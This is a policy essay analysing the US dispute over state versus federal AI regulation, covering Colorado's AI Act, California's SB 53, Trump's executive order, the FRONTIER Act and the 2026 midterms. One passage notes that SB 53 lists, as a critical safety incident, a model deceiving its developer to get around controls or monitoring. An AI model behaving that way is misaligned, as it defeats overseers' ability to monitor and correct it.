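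Suppose a lender outside those exemptions uses a commercial scoring system that approves 70 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants. That gap alone does not break the law. Colorado's act defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", and Sacks included the word "unlawful" when he described the definition but ignored it in his example. Under federal housing law, a lender can usually defend a neutral rule that causes a disparate impact by showing that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The lender can still lose if another method would meet that need with a smaller gap. Colorado's act does not set out this test, but the word "unlawful" most naturally refers to existing discrimination law.

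Sacks was right that a truthful, race-neutral output can contribute to unlawful discrimination, for example when a lender relies more heavily than necessary on an accurate credit score. But mortgage lenders faced that risk before Colorado acted. The state mainly added procedures for the lender and a duty on the developer.

The lender, as deployer, must use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It must run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact at least once a year, and tell applicants that it is using AI. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain the main reasons, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

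The developer's duty of care covers only risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. The developer must also give lenders information about the system's training data, limitations and testing, and report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general within 90 days. In December Sacks asked, in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, how developers were supposed to know all the ways people would use their models, but the duty of care does not require them to know this. A company selling a general chatbot would have a good defence if a lender used it to score mortgages without telling the company, though "intended" could be hard to define for a product sold as useful for almost anything.

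If the developer and the lender follow the required procedures, the act presumes that they used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. They also have a defence if they find and fix a violation through user feedback, testing or internal review while following a recognised risk management framework, such as that of the federal standards agency NIST. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

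None of this requires a developer to change a model's answers to favour a group. The act's definition of discrimination excludes the use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", but this permits such programmes without requiring them. Sacks had a better argument about incentives, since a nervous developer might adjust a scoring system to narrow the gaps between groups even where the law did not demand it, and some accuracy could be lost. That would still be very different from a chatbot giving politically slanted answers, which is what people usually mean by "woke AI". The Action Plan also tried to influence chatbots' answers, by telling agencies to buy only "truthful" and "ideologically neutral" language models, according to Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*. A rule for government purchases is less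 intrusive, though, than regulating every model on the market.

The hosts had a stronger case when they doubted that Colorado had thought the law through. When Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it, he objected in a letter to legislators, quoted by DLA Piper (2024), that it regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent" and created "a complex compliance regime". He also warned of a state-by-state "patchwork", The Colorado Sun (2024) reported, more than a year before the hosts complained of one. The bill had moved quickly. Senators introduced it on 10 April 2024, and both chambers had passed it by 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Consumer Reports welcomed the law as baseline protection but also wanted changes before it took effect. Colorado replaced it in 2026.

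Sacks's phrase "trap for startups" fits the Colorado law much better than it fits SB 53. A company with fewer than 50 employees that uses a hiring tool can skip the risk programme and the annual assessment if it meets certain conditions, but it still has to notify applicants and hear appeals. A 20-person company that builds and sells the tool gets no exemption for its size, and would have to write all the developer's documentation itself even if the underlying model belongs to someone else. The hosts spent their time on race and mortgages, though they could have made a strong case against the law on the burden to small developers alone.

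### The comparison with car emissions

Palihapitiya used the car industry to argue against having 50 sets of AI rules. California has long had its own emission standards, and he said that going from one set of rules to two had pushed most carmakers "towards barely break even or massively money losing". He expected AI companies to produce no economic gains under 50.

Carmakers' profits do not support this. General Motors made about $10 billion in 2023, and Toyota made far more. Some companies have lost heavily on the electric cars that California's rules push them to sell, including Ford, whose electric division lost about $5 billion in 2024. But carmakers also invested in electric cars to compete with Tesla and Chinese manufacturers and to meet rules in Europe and China, so California's rules explain only part of those losses.

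The history of car emissions rules also gives little support to a moratorium. When Congress took over regulating emissions in the 1960s, it barred most states from setting their own standards but let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones. It later let other states copy California's rules without changing them, so carmakers never faced more than two standards. Congress could treat frontier AI the same way by allowing SB 53 and letting other states adopt it word for word. This would remove most of the duplicate reporting that Sacks complained about and still leave the country with some rules.

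Calacanis defended California's car emissions standards. He remembered the smog in Los Angeles and said, without giving a source, that the rules had removed 70 per cent of the state's pollution. Sacks replied that California's rules end up applying everywhere because its market is so large and carmakers cannot build different cars for different states. Calacanis answered, "They did, though", and he was right, because manufacturers sold separate California versions of some models for years. Sacks then asked whether he wanted a different AI model for every state. This was a fairer point, because an AI developer has more reason than a carmaker to sell one product everywhere.

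This exchange rested on the old argument that states serve as laboratories, where one can try a policy while the others watch. The argument works best when a law's effects stay inside the state. Other states could have watched what happened to Colorado's employers and lenders before deciding whether to copy its law. But if California regulated how companies train models and every developer followed its rule nationwide, no state would remain for comparison. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it requires companies to publish reports, which anyone in the country can read, without changing the models people get.

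Calacanis ended the discussion "torn". He had moved to Texas for freedoms he could not get elsewhere and liked being able to choose a state for its laws. He distrusted the growing power of presidents, including Trump, but also disliked how states were writing their AI laws. He left it to Sacks to "come up with something good".

### Whether existing law is enough

Friedberg argued that states did not need most of these laws because existing civil and criminal statutes covered much of the harm people feared from AI. Hacking was already illegal, he said, and Sacks made the same point about discrimination. Friedberg thought a proper AI law would send people to jail if their AI killed someone, whereas the new laws gave officials power to inspect private companies and approve what they made. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made a related complaint when it asked Polis to veto Colorado's bill, saying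 that nobody had comprehensively analyzed the gaps in existing law before the bill was introduced.

Friedberg was right that both laws are mainly about oversight. Colorado's attorney general can demand a company's risk policies and impact assessments without first showing that anyone was harmed. But neither law has the approval system he described, and he did not discuss the limits of punishment after the fact. A company that contributed to a disaster costing billions might be unable to pay for it. Criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness, so a developer whose model behaved in a way nobody expected might not have committed a crime. People can hardly use their existing rights against discrimination if they do not know that software rejected them, and Colorado's notices and explanations would help them find out.

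Calacanis asked whether anyone could name something bad AI might do in the world that existing laws did not cover. He could not think of an example and asked listeners to email him one. SB 53 has an example in its list of critical safety incidents, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such an incident may hurt nobody, and the developer may have broken no other law, but the government would have good reason to want to know about it before something worse happened.

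### Sacks on the Senate defeat

Friedberg asked Sacks what chance preemption now had in Congress. Sacks said the moratorium had lacked support in both parties, partly because many Republicans were so angry at the big technology companies that they would not back anything that seemed to help them. He said these companies had censored conservatives, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. He thought the anger was justified but self-defeating, because without a federal standard Democratic states would write the rules.

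Blackburn's reasons for abandoning her deal with Cruz partly fit this account. But she had named children and creators as well as conservatives, and Sacks left out the Republican governors who had objected on grounds of states' rights. Palihapitiya had given a fuller explanation in July that included child safety and Tennessee's musicians. Sacks's omission matters because he expected more Republicans to "come on board" once they saw what Democratic states were doing. That might win over senators who worried mainly about censorship, but it gave those who wanted to protect their own states' laws little reason to change their minds. Among Republican-controlled states, Tennessee had its ELVIS Act and Texas had passed a broad AI law in June.

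## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, November 2025 to December 2026

House Republican leaders tried again six weeks after Sacks predicted that more Republicans would come to support preemption. On 17 November 2025, Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana said they were seeking support for a new ban on enforcing state AI laws. They wanted to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Members often attach unrelated measures to that bill because Congress nearly always passes it.

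Trump endorsed the plan the next day in a post that StateScoop reproduced in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). He repeated most of Sacks's October arguments, writing that state overregulation threatened growth, that some states were producing "Woke AI", and that China would easily catch up without "one Federal Standard". He said Congress could put the standard in the defence bill or pass it separately. But Scalise was offering another ban on enforcing state AI laws, and no one had yet written the federal standard.

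Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the measure "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that nobody could argue the measure had anything to do with defence. Palihapitiya had come closest to such an argument in July, when he compared state AI laws to competing armies. Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate. Congress passed the defence bill in December without the ban.

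### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main threats to the states. Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds, the broadband money a state has left after paying to build its networks. Cruz had eventually tied his condition mainly to a new $500 million fund, while Trump's condition applied to money that Congress had set aside in 2021 without mentioning AI laws.

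Sacks helped carry out the order and defended it in public. Trump assigned him and Kratsios to draft a recommendation for a federal law. A few days before the signing, Sacks wrote on X that the plan was not an "AI moratorium" but an attempt to settle a question of jurisdiction. He argued that developing a model in one state, training it in another, running it in a third and delivering it over a national network was interstate commerce, which the Constitution left to the federal government.

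Sacks was right that the order was not a moratorium, since every state could still enforce its laws. He was only half right about jurisdiction. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, which surely includes a model sold across the country. But states may generally regulate that commerce too until Congress displaces their rules, provided they do not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden trade excessively. This is why California could keep its pork law. Sacks had a good argument for Congress to act, but Congress had just declined to, and its inaction does not give the president its power.

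An executive order is an instruction to people who work for the president. Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws, and courts give the same force to regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. An executive order that isn't based on a power granted by Congress cannot cancel a state statute. Trump can have government lawyers challenge a state law in court, but they must persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. He can tell an agency to withhold a grant, but only on conditions that Congress has allowed the agency to impose. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after Trump signed the order that the president has no authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation".

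The order could still discourage legislators, who might not want to risk a lawsuit and the loss of broadband money over a law they cared little about. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, later that month despite the order.

### The March framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendation to Congress, which proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The hosts had called for a federal standard the previous October without saying what it should require. A speaker on the legal podcast Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described the document as three pages of widely spaced bullet points in seven sections, with very broad preemption of state AI laws and "very little in the way of federal policy". EPIC, which wanted more regulation, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

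The framework was a few pages of recommendations that proposed light federal rules and left the details to Congress. It had no legal force unless Congress turned it into a statute, so it could not give Blackburn the federal protections she had wanted in place before the states lost theirs.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's 2024 act, the one Sacks had attacked with his mortgage example, became the main target in court. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it, and so did the Justice Department. No judge had ruled on either challenge when Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system is used to make decisions about them. The old one had also required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess their systems every year. EPIC complained that the legislature had removed "many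 important safety and testing requirements".

The administration could fairly count this as a success, because the law it disliked most was gone. The lawsuits probably added urgency to a revision that was coming anyway, though it is hard to say how much they contributed. Polis had criticised the act the day he signed it, business groups had lobbied against it ever since, and legislators had postponed it in 2025, before the task force existed.

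The replacement also left the legal argument unsettled. The Justice Department could have used a win as precedent against other states, while a loss to Colorado would have weakened the threat behind the executive order.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. In the draft, reported by Broadband Breakfast, the commissioners argued that Colorado's AI Act and similar state laws were "impliedly preempted" where they conflicted with federal regulation. Polis had signed the replacement for Colorado's act nearly seven weeks earlier.

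Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, a state rule gives way when a company cannot obey both it and a federal rule, or when it obstructs what Congress was trying to do, even if Congress never mentions state law. Trump had told the FTC in his December order to apply this doctrine to AI. Federal law forbids companies to deceive their customers. The argument is that a state law requiring a developer to alter truthful answers would force the developer to deceive people, and so must yield.

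This theory repeats Sacks's mortgage argument and has the same weakness, because Colorado's original act did not require companies to make a model give false answers. The theory would be stronger against a state law that did require them to.

EPIC told the commission on 31 July that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is slightly too broad, since agencies can sometimes preempt state law through binding regulations. But a policy statement, unlike a regulation, only explains how the commission reads the law, and judges are free to read the law differently.

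### States keep legislating

Sacks had warned in October that California's SB 53 would be the first of many such laws, and states did pass more. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Illinois then passed the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, also wrote that California would soon certify the independent evaluators who work with these companies, and that Hochul wanted to build on the RAISE Act.

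Trahan argued that SB 53 had "debunked" the claim that regulation would give China the lead, since many of the world's top AI companies were still in California. But eleven months is a short time to test this, and companies could not have escaped the law by moving, because it applies wherever their offices are. Her evidence counts against the stronger predictions that state rules would cripple the industry, but it cannot show whether 20 or 30 such laws would do more harm than one.

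### From a three-year preemption to the FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a federal statute came from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. On 4 June they released a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley (2026), in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. The proposed preemption was shorter and narrower than the House moratorium of 2025, and the draft paired it with a federal policy. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan still did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

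Later that summer the two introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over what their own agencies buy.

This is close to the division that Calacanis and Palihapitiya arrived at in July 2025 while talking about self-driving cars, in which Washington would regulate the models and states would regulate how people use them. It also resembles Amodei's proposal a month earlier to replace state disclosure rules with a federal one. Section 9(b) would preserve a state law on landlords' screening software, which the House moratorium would have blocked. However, much depends on who counts as a developer. Broadband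 Breakfast asked whether the exceptions would still apply if courts read the word broadly, as they might for a hospital that adapts an open model for its own patients.

On 19 November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption" in a section-by-section outline of a revised bill. Under this approach, federal law overrides state laws that protect people less than it does and leaves more protective ones in place.

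Deadlines for reporting dangerous incidents show how a federal floor differs from a moratorium. California gives frontier developers 15 days in most cases, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. If Congress set a national deadline of seven days and let states require faster reporting, California's 15-day deadline would shorten to seven, New York could keep its 72 hours, and developers in Texas, which has no such rule, would also have seven days. The House moratorium would have stopped California and New York from enforcing their deadlines without setting a national one. Developers could then have reported late or not at all, unless another law required them to report.

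A federal floor addresses the complaint that Washington wanted to take protections away and offer nothing in return. It only partly addresses Sacks's objection, because states could still go beyond the federal minimum in 50 different ways. A developer could simplify compliance by reporting everything within 72 hours, which works for deadlines because the stricter rule is obvious. It works less well if one state sets a shorter deadline but counts fewer events as incidents. Someone would have to decide which law is "more protective", and if courts had to decide, companies could wait years for an answer.

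Trahan also wants stronger federal duties, and described a version that would give independent evaluators a place inside the largest AI companies and require developers to report near misses. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model whose developer had failed to control a catastrophic risk. This federal power to pause models would be much closer to what Friedberg and Calacanis feared in October 2025, when they wrongly described SB 53 as a system of official approval. A different majority in Congress could make a national standard stricter than the state laws, although the hosts had assumed it would be less strict.

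### Sacks outside the White House

Five days after the December order, the radio host Hugh Hewitt interviewed Sacks and introduced him as the AI and crypto "czar" and chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Hewitt, *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI*, 2025). By 8 June 2026, Sacks was the "former" czar in Moriarty's Fox Business report, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). He kept some influence, probably through the council. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a "top Trump adviser on AI". That month Trump said he would appoint an AI czar. *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems* (Gold, 2026) interpreted this as an attempt to improve the industry's poor publicity.

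Sacks's emphasis changed over the year. In October 2025 he blamed the states and wanted Washington to set a single standard. In June 2026 he told Fox Business that overregulation by Washington could cost America its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months. In September he told CBS News that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

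These positions are consistent if he wanted a federal standard mainly to keep regulation light. His suspicion of the federal government was also not new, since he had warned on the podcast in 2025 that governments might use AI to control people. But the positions weaken his claim that the dispute was only about jurisdiction, because someone who cared mainly about which government made the rules would have welcomed a strict federal law as readily as a loose one.

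### The midterm elections

Congress passed no preemption law before the 3 November elections. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published by News From The States in late September, predicted at most a weak measure on AI's electricity costs. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027.

Trahan took the result as a demand for rules on AI. She pointed out that voters in ten states had voted on more than 40 local data-centre measures and chosen limits in all but one. Those votes show strong opposition to data centres, but people may object to data centres' use of local water and power without having a view on whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI models. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) noted that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. They expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but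 thought the new Congress could bring in a federal standard.

A straightforward ban on state AI laws now has little chance in the House. A statute that sets federal rules has a better chance, though it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, a publication on AI policy, predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was more cautious, recalling that Congress had debated regulating social media for years after 2016 without passing anything meaningful and had left regulation largely to judges and juries.

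Preemption will probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Republicans and AI companies have wanted one set of rules in exchange for accepting federal regulation, and a federal floor that states could add to would give them regulation without uniformity. Obernolte put his name to a bill that would stop states from adding to developers' duties in three areas, whereas Trahan's revision would let them add as much as they liked.
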